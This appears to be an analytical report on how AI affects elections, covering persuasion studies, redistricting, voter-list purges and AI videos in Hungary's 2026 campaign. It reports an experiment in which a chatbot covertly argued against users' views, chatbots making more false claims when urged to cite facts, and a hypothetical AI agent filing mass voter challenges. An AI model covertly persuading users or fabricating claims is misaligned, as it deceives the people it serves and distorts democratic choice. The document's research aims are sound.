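The amount of information a model provides is the main factor in how persuasive it is. In the 2025 British experiments, a model instructed to use facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one instructed only to be as persuasive as it could. Conversations with more checkable claims generally changed more minds.

AI also beat the debaters by writing faster and at greater length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

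Tailoring messages to each voter added little to their persuasive effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants' opinions and backgrounds, the effect rose by less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A government's files on its citizens may therefore help it find people more than persuade them.

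Training for persuasion made more difference than adding computing power. In one method, a model writes at least twelve possible replies and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picks the one most likely to change the reader's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. Increasing a model's computing power tenfold added only about 1.6 points. An opposition party, or an incumbent in a poor country, could therefore have a persuasive chatbot without building a leading model.

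### The cost to accuracy

Instructing a chatbot to use more facts also led it to state more falsehoods. Across the British experiments, 81 percent of chatbot claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the share fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence. AIhub reports that David Rand, an author of both 2025 studies, suspects that a model asked for more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones.

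The falsehoods do not seem to persuade people. When researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In Lin's experiments, the models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though researchers had told them to stick to facts.

Listeners are poor at noticing false claims, so someone else has to check them, usually journalists or an opposing campaign. In the study of human experts, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Where the incumbent has already weakened both journalists and the opposition, a chatbot's false claims are more likely to go unanswered.

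### Why ordinary users are harder to persuade

Paid participants have agreed to discuss politics and usually stay until the end, but voters at home can ignore the message, change the subject or close the program. Velez and colleagues measured how much this difference matters.

Researchers built a chatbot like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

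The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point. In a hypothetical referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with an estimated 1 point for hidden persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

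This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. The researchers had chosen the topic because it relates to work and money, which people often ask about. Only 0.3 percent of conversations were about immigration, and 0.04 percent were about abortion.

Even people who received the arguments changed their views much less than those in the open conversation. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a hidden attempt to persuade, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw more of these brief mentions were no more persuaded than people who saw fewer.

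Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. This gives a company a commercial reason not to manipulate people, but that reason would be weaker for a state-backed chatbot with little competition. The experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company that retrained its model to persuade might have a larger effect, although outside researchers could detect a change by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

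Political conversations are rare outside the experiment too. Velez and colleagues cite figures for one week in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent. These figures are compatible with the surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of people use chatbots to learn about elections, since someone who asks one question about a candidate may ask hundreds about other things.

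### Chatbots in real campaigns

Campaigns try to get around this by contacting voters first. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and invited them to question an AI assistant. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the result doesn't show whether the assistant helped.

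A rough calculation shows why the reply rate matters:

**votes gained = people contacted × share who reply × share of those persuaded**

If the assistant had changed one vote in ten among those who replied, the rate in Canada and Poland, it would have gained 1,100,000 × 0.9% × 10%, or about 1,000 votes, which is fewer than one per thousand people contacted. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by about 2.5 voters per thousand people in the 2018 US midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. Turnout and persuasion are different goals, but a reminder to vote may help a campaign more than a chatbot that most people ignore.

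Companies that sell these systems report better engagement. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at one firm says 5 to 10 percent of people respond and some talk to the chatbot for hours. He also says the firm's 2.5 million messages in 2026 produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred messages. The two figures may be consistent if the firm texted people several times.

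*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching voters. The saving depends on finding enough people who are willing to talk to a chatbot, which the researchers consider the main obstacle.

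### Does the incumbent gain more?

If both sides can use persuasive chatbots on similar terms, the result is ordinary campaigning. The playing field tilts when one side controls the models, the platforms or the rules, or can reach many more voters. A simplified formula shows how reach and persuasion combine:

**incumbent's net gain = share persuaded × (incumbent's reach − opposition's reach)**

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Incumbent reaches | Opposition reaches | Share persuaded | Incumbent's net gain |
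|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% of voters | 20% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| AI makes both sides more persuasive | 60% | 20% | 5% | 2 points |
| AI also helps the opposition reach more people | 60% | 45% | 5% | 0.75 points |

In the second row, both sides have equally good chatbots, but the incumbent's advantage more than doubles because his reaches three times as many people. The opposition is better off than before only if AI also closes most of the gap in reach. The formula assumes that both sides persuade at the same rate, which may understate how persuasive the opposition is. Chatbots persuade mainly with information, and voters who have watched state television for years have probably heard the government's arguments already.

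There is a reasonable case that AI helps challengers more than ruling parties. A ruling party already has speechwriters, translators and friendly journalists, but a small party that cannot get on television may have none. With AI, the small party can now answer voters' questions in every local language, and if it runs the model on its own computers, no supplier can switch it off. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

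Challengers have also found ways around state media. Feldstein and Joshi write that new channels of communication and the exposure of official corruption helped unseat Hungary's government in 2026, and that young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced leaders from office in Nepal and Bangladesh. These examples show the value of reaching people, but they are not evidence that persuasive chatbots were decisive.

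Reaching a large audience is still difficult, which favours incumbents. AI can write a million messages, but the sender still needs phone numbers and people who want to read them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that audience size varies far more than the persuasiveness of a message, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. An incumbent who controls the main television stations can advertise a chatbot every evening. He might also build it into an app that people need for pensions or school places.

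Control of the models could matter even if everyone can use them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the best models can decide which positions those models argue for. Most governments have no such company at home, but they can threaten the foreign ones that operate in their country. Freely available models limit this power if they are nearly as persuasive as the best commercial ones.

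Incumbents can also abuse rules that sound fair. NPR reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota have to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. This is a sensible protection if officials apply it to everyone, but an electoral commission full of loyalists could fine the opposition for every missing notice and overlook the ruling party's violations.

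An incumbent may use a chatbot to defend an unfair election. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on WhatsApp around Brazil's October 2026 elections. It tests whether short conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories and increase trust among people who are sceptical of the electoral authorities. Such conversations could protect democracy where elections are honest, but if the incumbent has packed the electoral commission, they could persuade voters to trust officials they are right to doubt.

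## Does AI help incumbents bend election rules, voter lists and state spending?

So far, AI has made little difference to most of these tactics. Ordinary software already draws districts and compares voter lists, and the harder task for an incumbent is usually winning a vote in the legislature or surviving a court case. AI could help most with tasks that involve reading and writing in bulk, such as challenging thousands of registrations, drafting many rule changes at once or choosing which citizens should receive a benefit, but there is little evidence that incumbents have used it this way.

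### How district lines turn votes into seats

Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts so that one party wins more seats than its votes would otherwise bring. Suppose 1,000 people vote in ten districts of 100 voters each, and 450 of them support the governing party. The party draws seven districts that it wins with 55 supporters each, and its other 65 supporters live in the remaining three.

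| | Governing party's votes | Seats won | Votes after a six-point swing | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven target districts | 55 in each (385) | 7 | 49 in each (343) | 0 |
| Three other districts | 65 in total | 0 | 47 in total | 0 |
| All ten districts | 450 | 7 | 390 | 0 |

The party wins seven of ten seats with a minority of the vote, but if six voters in every hundred change sides, it loses all seven. A more cautious mapmaker could aim for six seats. With 64 supporters in each of six districts, the party would survive a swing of 13 points.

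The table doesn't show what a fair result would be. If the party's supporters were spread evenly across the ten districts, it would have 45 votes in each and win no seats, even if nobody had rigged the map. A gap between a party's share of the votes and its share of the seats is therefore weak evidence of gerrymandering, because part of it may come from where people live.

### Maps drawn by computer

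Programs can separate the effects of geography from those of manipulation by drawing thousands of alternative maps under the same legal rules. In recombination, a common method, the program merges two neighbouring districts, splits the merged area at random into two connected districts with nearly equal populations, and repeats this with other pairs. Analysts then use past election results to calculate how many seats each party would have won on every map. If the governing party wins seven seats on the official map but only four or five on almost all the others, geography is a poor explanation for the extra seats.

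A party can use the same method to find a map that favours it. The program makes a short run of random changes, keeps whichever map gives the party the most seats, and starts again from there.

Moon Duchin, a data scientist, used both techniques in an expert report on Texas's 2025 congressional map, which the Texas NAACP (2025) submitted to the Supreme Court. She wanted to know whether the pursuit of Republican seats could explain the racial make-up of the new districts. For each of three regions, she generated hundreds of thousands of maps, discarded those that were worse for Republicans than the official map or failed other tests, and compared the official map with 40,000 of those that remained. Around Dallas, the minority share of adult citizens was unusually low in two districts and unusually high in a third, all within the most extreme 2 percent of the comparison maps. Duchin concluded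 that the mapmaker had used race. Her program produced tens of thousands of maps at least as good for Republicans as the official one, so a party could have used it to find such a map.

### One mapmaker in Texas

The Texas map also shows how little labour gerrymandering takes. Adam Kincaid, the Republican strategist who drew it, testified that he worked without staff. Texas publishes election results by precinct, but Kincaid estimated party support for census blocks, which can be as small as a single building. He started with records of which party's primary each person had voted in. If 600 people in a precinct had voted and he knew the primary choices of 200, he assigned those 200 to their home blocks and spread the other 400 votes evenly.

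Kincaid said that each of the five districts Republicans hoped to gain had to be one Trump carried by at least ten points in 2024, or roughly 55 to 45, the margin in the example above. He also could not let Trump's support in any Republican incumbent's district drop from above 60 percent to below it.

A language model could clean up such records or write some of the code, but it would save the work of a few people at most. There is no good public evidence that a language model drew any of the district maps of 2025 and 2026. Some researchers hope to use language models to make maps fairer. In *Agentmandering* (2025), one model represents the Democrats and another the Republicans, and they negotiate over the districts.

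### The American redistricting of 2025 and 2026

American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, Trump urged Republican states to do it early. By June 2026, Republicans thought they could gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in two, according to ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026). Legislators, judges and voters kept both parties from going further.

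| What happened | States |
|---|---|
| The legislature or a commission adopted a map that favoured Republicans | Texas, Missouri, North Carolina, Ohio, Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana, Alabama |
| Voters approved a map that favoured Democrats | California |
| A judge imposed a map that favoured Democrats | Utah |
| Legislators rebuffed their own party's push | Kansas, Indiana, South Carolina (Republican); Illinois, Maryland (Democratic) |
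| The state's highest court struck down a map that voters had approved | Virginia |

In Texas, two of three federal judges blocked the new map because they thought race had shaped it, but the Supreme Court lifted their order on 4 December 2025, according to the state's *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026). The Court then made such challenges harder nationwide in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Since 2019 it had held that federal courts cannot hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering, so challengers often relied on the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in elections. *Callais* requires them to separate race from politics. They must draw any alternative map without using race, and it must achieve all the state's lawful aims, including partisan ones, as well as the state's own map does.

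The Court justified this partly on the grounds that experts can now generate millions of maps, so a challenger with a good case should easily find a suitable alternative. Computer-drawn maps had been one of the challengers' best tools, and the Court used them as a reason to require more of challengers. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a state now "need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Redistricting*, 2026).

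Voters swung to the Democrats in November 2026, giving them at least 257 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives. Republicans lost most of the seats they had redrawn to gain, although Trump would have won more than 54 percent of the vote in all but one of those districts in 2024 (Associated Press, *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*, 2026). *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) lists nine redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or leaning Democratic, and Republicans lost all nine. In Texas's 35th district, which Kincaid had drawn to be about 55 percent for Trump, the Republican got 42.6 percent.

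Under the new lines, some Republicans also lost the advantage of being known to their voters. Monica De La Cruz's Texas district kept its partisan balance, but about three in five of its voting-age residents had been added from other districts, and she lost to a well-known singer.

Redistricting nonetheless helped Republicans overall. *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) estimates that they won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new lines helped them in Texas and Florida but may have backfired in North Carolina. The Harvard political scientist Kosuke Imai had predicted this before the election, saying that Republicans would do badly but would have done worse without the new maps. His simulations found widespread gerrymandering but only a small net advantage in seats nationally, according to Harvard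 Griffin GSAS's *How Much Will Gerrymandering Impact the 2026 Midterms?*. The two parties' efforts presumably partly cancelled out. An opposition that controlled no states could not have retaliated with new maps as California did.

### Matching voter lists

Election offices have good reason to compare voter lists with other records, because voters die, move away and sometimes register twice. But it is hard to tell when two records belong to the same person. Often the only details that appear in both lists are a name and a date of birth, and in large populations different people often have the same name and birth date.

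Suppose one state has 500 registered voters called John Smith and another has 400. That makes 500 × 400 = 200,000 possible pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, then

**expected coincidental matches = 200,000 ÷ 21,900 ≈ 9**

About nine pairs of different men would look like one man registered in two states. The true number would probably be higher, because names go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be close in age. If the lists also included the last four digits of each person's social security number, the expected number of such pairs would fall by a factor of 10,000, to about 0.001.

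Better software cannot replace the missing digits. If two records contain only the same common name and birth date, no program can tell whether they describe one person or two. A language model may still find real matches that a simpler program would miss, by matching "Bill" to "William" or spotting a typing error.

Crosscheck, a system run by Kansas, compared voter records from different states by first name, last name and date of birth. At its height it covered nearly 100 million records from more than two dozen states. Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated in 2020 that at most about one voter in 4,000 had voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They calculated that cancelling the older of two matching registrations, a strategy suggested to states, could block about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Kansas suspended the programme in 2019 to settle a lawsuit.

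Even with better data, states can wrongly flag voters as having moved. A group of states shares driving licence and other records through the Electronic Registration Information Center. Gregory Huber and colleagues found that at least 4 percent of the Wisconsin voters it had flagged as having probably moved then voted from the address where they were registered. The rate was about twice as high for minority voters as for white voters. Nine Republican-led states left the group in 2022 and 2023, which made their own lists harder to check.

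### Checks on citizenship

Citizenship checks often fail because the records are out of date. An immigrant may show a foreign passport when applying for a driving licence, then become a citizen and register to vote. In 2019 Texas used licence records to flag about 95,000 registered voters as possible non-citizens. Within days, officials found that roughly 25,000 of them had been naturalised, and the state later withdrew the list.

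In 2025 the federal government upgraded SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, so that states could submit their entire voter lists. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724. This was a big improvement on 2019 because the records were better. But in Travis County, which includes Austin, state files already held proof of citizenship for about a quarter of the voters flagged. Non-citizen voters are so rare that even a small error rate can produce many false alarms, as with the search for protest organisers.

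Officials and judges decide what happens to the people a system flags. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the last 90 days before a federal election. In October 2024 a judge stopped an Alabama programme for breaking this rule, after an official testified that about 2,000 of the 3,251 people flagged were eligible. Two weeks later the Supreme Court let Virginia continue a similar programme.

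Software has flagged far more people in India. Before West Bengal's 2026 state election, the Election Commission compared current voters with a list from 2002 and found "logical discrepancies" for more than 12 million of them, such as a parent's name spelt differently or an implausible age gap between parent and child. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the names and give people a chance to respond. Flagging this many people burdens voters even if every eligible person eventually stays on the list, because many of those flagged have to find documents and attend a hearing.

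### Mass challenges to registrations

In some American states, private citizens can also challenge a voter's eligibility, and a 2021 law in Georgia confirmed that one person may challenge any number of voters. ProPublica reported in 2023 that six people had filed about 89,000 of the nearly 100,000 challenges in the state since the law passed. Around 11,100 challenges succeeded, and most of these gave the voter a "challenged" status, which can mean having to show extra proof at the polls.

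Challengers produce such numbers by comparing voter lists with other databases, such as changes of postal address. Georgia activists developed a program for this called EagleAI, which, despite its name, mainly searches and compares public records. Using older, cruder tools, the group True the Vote announced challenges to 364,000 voters before Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021. Most counties rejected the challenges, and a federal judge later found that the group's list "utterly lacked reliability", although he ruled that the group had not illegally intimidated voters.

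An AI agent could make weak challenges to voter registrations look stronger by searching for each voter online, attaching a property record or social media post from another state, and writing a separate complaint. If it filed 10,000 complaints in one county and each took an official 15 minutes to check, the office would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one person, and the election might be two months away. Officials could use AI to sort the complaints, but a person would still have to make the final decisions and hold any hearings. This is one of the clearer ways AI could tilt an election, though no case on this scale is publicly known.

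### Keeping candidates off the ballot

Many countries require candidates to collect signatures from voters, which lets officials disqualify candidates by rejecting signatures. In Moscow's 2019 city council election, the commission disqualified opposition candidates if it judged more than 10 percent of their signatures invalid. It checked names against an interior ministry database, and several candidates showed that it had rejected signatures from genuine supporters because officials had mistyped the supporters' details.

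Officials can abuse the threshold in software that compares handwriting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loose setting rejects 2 percent of genuine signatures and a strict one rejects 12 percent. Under Moscow's rule, a candidate who submits only genuine signatures would pass with the loose setting and fail with the strict one. A loyal commission could apply the strict setting only to the opposition and blame the software.

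Incumbents rarely need AI to stop a leading rival. In March 2025 Istanbul University annulled the degree of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the city's mayor and President Erdoğan's main challenger. Turkish presidents must have a degree. Police detained İmamoğlu the next day. The government needed a legal argument, a cooperative university and courts unlikely to intervene, but not a large staff. As with other harassment, AI might matter more against minor opponents, for example by checking the papers of hundreds of local candidates for mistakes.

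### Drafting rules and finding loopholes

Batista lists many rules a leader can change before an election, including who may stand, how votes become seats, who sits on the election commission and how much money the commission gets. Each change needs a legal text that fits with existing law. Lawyers once had to write these texts themselves, but language models can now produce a usable first draft in minutes. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law on water meters before its sponsor revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

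Governments have also used AI to review existing rules in bulk. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Trump administration planned to use an AI tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and select up to half for removal. One department had already used it to decide on more than 1,000 sections in under two weeks. Reviewing election law would be a much smaller job. An official could ask a model to find every deadline, form and definition that the election commission can change without a vote in parliament, and to estimate which party each change would help.

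It is uncertain how well AI could find loopholes in election law. Tax scholars have proposed using it to search for loopholes in tax law, but there is little published evidence on election law, and a model may cite a legal power that doesn't exist. Using AI to draft many changes at once could still help an incumbent, because critics have to explain each one to voters and judges. An opposition party could use the same models to summarise a 400-page bill overnight, but it would still lack the votes to stop the bill.

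Where citizens can propose or overturn laws, AI may help the opposition by making drafting easier. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* imagines AI writing a citizens' initiative and organising the signature drive in days, work that once took activists years. The article treats this as a danger, but petitions can also restrain an incumbent. In Missouri, opponents of the new congressional map petitioned for a statewide vote. A Republican official had the power to reject the petition, but the vote went ahead, and Missourians firmly defeated the map in November 2026.

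### Spending public money on swing voters

A government that wants to buy votes with public money gains most by spending it on people who might change their minds. Suppose it can give grants to 1,000 households, each counted as one vote, and a grant wins over one undecided household in five. If 10 percent of all households are undecided, giving out the grants at random wins 1,000 × 10% × 20% = 20 votes. If a classifier finds a group in which 30 percent are undecided, giving the grants to that group wins 60 votes.

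Incumbents can also target state spending for electoral gain with a spreadsheet, though more crudely than with AI. Before Australia's 2019 election, the sports minister's office kept a colour-coded list of grant applications that showed which party held each constituency. The Auditor-General found that the awards had favoured marginal seats and seats the government hoped to win. Australia is a democracy with an independent auditor, and the scandal that followed shows that exposure can damage a government politically.

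AI would let the government single out individual people, but only if it combined its records on benefits, health and taxes with the ruling party's voter records. Human Rights Watch reported that before Hungary's 2022 election, the government used contact details from COVID-19 vaccination registrations to send people political messages. Software made this easy, but the important step was the decision to use the data. A language model could now tailor each message to its recipient, but the persuasion experiments suggest that having everyone's phone number matters more than tailoring.

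There is especially little evidence on AI-targeted benefits and contracts. To study benefits, as with selective tax audits, an outsider would need lists of names that governments are unlikely to release. Contracts are easier to study because many governments publish them. An unusual number of single-bidder tenders, for instance, can be a sign of favouritism.

### The same tools in other hands

Election authorities, auditors and observers can use these methods too. Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called Alice to read new tender notices every day and alert auditors to suspicious ones. At a meeting in December 2025, Southern African election commissions discussed using AI for voter engagement, efficiency and cybersecurity, according to International IDEA's *Report of the Regional Roundtable, Artificial Intelligence in Electoral Processes*. They also discussed biased algorithms and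 the exclusion of people without digital access.

AI has helped detect old-fashioned election fraud. The political scientist Francisco Cantú trained an image classifier to recognise altered numbers on tally sheets from Mexico's 1988 presidential election. He applied it to more than 50,000 sheets, which would have taken human readers months to check, and found signs of alteration on about a third. But he published the result in 2019, three decades after the ruling party's candidate took office.

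Faster detection may not change the outcome either. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, opposition volunteers collected printed tallies from more than 80 percent of voting machines, scanned them and put them online within days. The tallies showed their candidate had won by a wide margin, but Nicolás Maduro controlled the electoral council, the supreme court and the army, and he stayed in office.

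### Where labour was the limit

| Step | What mainly limits it | How much AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a skewed map | Very little, since one expert with ordinary software can do it | Hardly at all |
| Adopt the map and keep it | Votes in the legislature, courts and sometimes a referendum | Not at all |
| Match voter lists | Missing or outdated information | A little |
| Prepare thousands of challenges | Labour | A lot |
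| Cancel the registrations | Officials, judges and legal deadlines | Not at all |
| Disqualify a leading rival | Control of a commission or court | Hardly at all |
| Search many candidates' papers for mistakes | Labour | Probably a lot |
| Draft dozens of rule changes | Lawyers' time | A lot |
| Pass them | Votes in the legislature | Not at all |
| Choose people for benefits and messages | Analysts' time and access to combined records | A lot, if the government has the records |

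AI is therefore most useful to incumbents who already have the legislative votes and loyal judges they need. A faster way to draw maps would not have swayed the Indiana senators who rejected their party's map. A government with a two-thirds majority and a loyal constitutional court, such as Orbán's in its early years, can pass almost anything its lawyers write, so faster drafting would let it change more rules before the next election.

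## What happened in elections where ruling parties used AI?

Ruling parties and their allies relied heavily on AI-generated video before Hungary's election in April 2026 and the American midterms that November, and did badly in both. In India and Bangladesh, governments whose supporters used AI stayed in office in 2024. In Pakistan the same year, a jailed opposition leader used an AI clone of his voice to campaign. No credible study has found that AI decided any of these elections, but few researchers have tried to measure its effect on votes.

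### The field Orbán built

After Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, it could write a new constitution on its own. It enlarged the Constitutional Court, filled it with loyalists and packed the election commission. Its allies took over much of the press. Levitsky and Way recount that in 2014 a pro-government company borrowed from two banks with government ties to buy Origo, a leading news site that had been highly critical of Orbán. By late 2018 Fidesz's allies controlled more than 500 outlets.

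The electoral rules favour whichever party comes first. Voters choose 106 of the 199 members of parliament in single-member districts and the rest from national party lists. Because Fidesz abolished the second round, a candidate can win a district with 40 percent of the vote if the opposition is divided. Fidesz also introduced "winner compensation", which adds the votes a winning candidate received beyond those needed to win to her party's list total. A candidate who wins by 25,000 votes to 20,000 adds 4,999 votes to the list. These rules and redrawn districts gave Fidesz its two-thirds majority in 2014 with less than half of the vote.

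Fear of losing work also kept people out of opposition politics. The political scientist Hanna Folsz told Gultasli in *Even Deeply Entrenched Competitive Authoritarian Regimes Have Vulnerabilities* that several opposition politicians she interviewed had lost their jobs. Others described acquaintances who would not look at them at a street stall for fear an employer would find out.

Fidesz was still changing the rules before the 2026 election. According to ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), the authorities redrew more than a third of the districts in 2024 without an independent body, and parliament removed the limits on campaign spending. The election commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the cases it received before the vote.

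### AI in the Fidesz campaign

The early AI videos were crude. Telex's *Fidesz and AI* (2025) describes one from an online club for Orbán's supporters, in which black slime representing an "LGBTQ lobby" infects children until they find shelter under an umbrella in Fidesz's colour.

Some later videos were realistic enough to deceive viewers. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, Fidesz's campaign director (no relation to the prime minister), posted a 38-second video in which Péter Magyar, leader of the opposition party Tisza, appeared to promise pension cuts. Reuters reported that Magyar called it a deepfake and said he would file a criminal complaint. A few months earlier, the government's AI commissioner had said that the technology had no place in a campaign, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025).

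Much of the material came from groups close to the party. One of them, the National Resistance Movement, had a founder on Fidesz's candidate list. From mid-June 2025 it spent more than €1.5 million promoting its posts on Facebook and YouTube, more than any other political organisation in the European Union, according to The Sun Malaysia. In one of its AI videos, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, phones Magyar and orders him to send money to Ukraine. Viktor Orbán also posted the video. In his caption, quoted in Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*, he called the scene "only the work of artificial intelligence" but warned that it could become reality after the election.

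The most notorious video showed a girl waiting for her father to return from a war, and then his execution. It drew about 714,000 and 842,000 views on the two Fidesz pages that posted it, according to Political Capital, a Budapest research institute. RBC-Ukraine reported that the prime minister's chief of staff defended the video as reflecting the reality of war.

ODIHR says the posts by Fidesz and Orbán labelled both videos as AI-generated, but EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), which draws on work by the Hungarian fact-checkers Lakmusz, describes them as unlabelled. Copies on other pages may have lacked the label. EDMO nevertheless considers most of the campaign's AI content fairly easy to recognise, and Lakmusz decided that these two videos did not need a fact-check.

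In EDMO's view, Fidesz spread disinformation mainly through misleading edits of real footage. The Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi had said that Hungary's situation did *not* call for conscription, but Fidesz's youth wing cut the sentence so that he seemed to demand it. A government pamphlet for pensioners repeated the false quotation. The National Resistance Movement then made the claim more vivid with an AI video that included the clip and showed Ruszin-Szendi and Magyar breaking into a young couple's home and forcing the man into the army.

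Pro-government media also published an AI-written "Tisza programme" with absurd promises such as a tax on pets. *Hungary's 2026 Election* (Krekó, Demény and colleagues) reports that a tabloid about these promises went to every household despite a court ruling. A language model can write such a programme for almost nothing, but printing and delivering a tabloid nationwide is still expensive.

AI videos also helped Fidesz's allies get round a ban on political advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Google had stopped accepting political ads in the EU by October 2025. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz, government agencies and their allies had spent €9.2 million on such ads, 87 percent of the Hungarian total. Political Capital found that fictional scenes without recognisable politicians seemed to pass the platforms' filters more easily. Meta usually removed the ads eventually,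 but advertisers could submit them again. Even so, most paid political advertising disappeared, and Fidesz lost much of its advantage online.

EDMO found far less AI content from the opposition. An outlet close to the Democratic Coalition, a smaller party, ran AI videos against postal voting by Hungarians abroad. Some pro-Orbán content had no known author. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 anonymous accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos supporting Orbán or attacking Magyar.

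### Did voters believe it?

Political Capital surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone in late March 2026, and 73 percent said they had seen AI-generated political content on social media. Among people who had seen deepfakes, 52 percent had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 percent had believed a fake. Ninety percent considered using such tools in politics entirely unacceptable.

The true share of people who believed a fake may be higher than 37 percent, because people who still believe one don't know they have a mistake to report. Disapproval is also weak evidence that the videos failed, because people can object to a video that frightened them. Experts cited by EDMO warn that AI content can stir strong emotions even in viewers who know it is artificial.

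Surveys about the campaign's main message are more informative. Many of the AI videos supported Fidesz's claim that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Yet the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. In another poll, 62 percent rejected the claim that Ukraine and Western actors were trying to draw the country in, although 78 percent of government supporters accepted it. Political Capital concludes that the campaign reinforced the views of loyal voters and persuaded few others. The polls don't show the effect of AI videos separately from that of the billboards, broadcasts and speeches with the same message.

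### The size of the defeat

Turnout reached a record 79.6 percent. Tisza won 55.8 percent of the party-list votes cast inside Hungary, and Fidesz won 36.3 percent. Orbán conceded before officials had counted half the votes, according to Talking Points Memo's *Three Lessons From Hungary on How to Beat Competitive Authoritarianism*.

| Party and year | Share of list vote | Seats won (of 199) | Seats if shared in proportion to votes |
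|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz, 2014 | 45% | 133 | about 93 |
| Tisza, 2026 | 55.8% | 141 | about 113 |
| Fidesz, 2026 | 36.3% | 52 | about 74 |
| Mi Hazánk (radical right), 2026 | 5.9% | 6 | about 12 |

The last column divides the seats proportionally among the parties that entered parliament. *How Orbán Defeated Himself* (2026) argues that the electoral system that had kept Orbán in power contributed to his downfall. The table supports a narrower claim, that the system made a clear win much larger. Under proportional rules, Tisza would still have had a majority, but it would have been about 20 seats short of the 133 it needed to change the constitution.

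### Competing explanations

Many accounts of the election start with the economy. Freedom House's *After the election* (2026) notes that Hungary's economy had barely grown for several years. *Beyond Election Day*, by Democracy International, which sent monitors, lists inflation, corruption, failing public services and the enrichment of the elite as decisive issues. A scandal over a clemency decision had also forced the president and the justice minister to resign in 2024. Magyar, until then a government insider, broke with Orbán during the scandal.

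Discontent alone would not have been enough, because many unhappy voters had come to see another Orbán victory as inevitable. They needed an alternative that could win. Several opposition parties stood aside for Tisza in 2026, which mattered in districts where the candidate with the most votes wins. But the opposition had also united behind a joint list in 2022, and Fidesz still won 135 seats, so unity helps to explain the 2026 result only in combination with something that had changed since then.

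*How Civil Society Defeated Orbán* (Folsz, 2026) argues that the new element was local organisation. More than 2,500 "Tisza Islands", semi-independent groups of up to 50 people, formed within eighteen months. They did charity work, passed on political news and supplied campaign workers and money that the party lacked. Members could help without being publicly linked to the party, so employers and tax inspectors found it harder to punish them. Magyar meanwhile toured small towns where Fidesz had been strongest, and *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) credits him with winning over former Orbán voters there.

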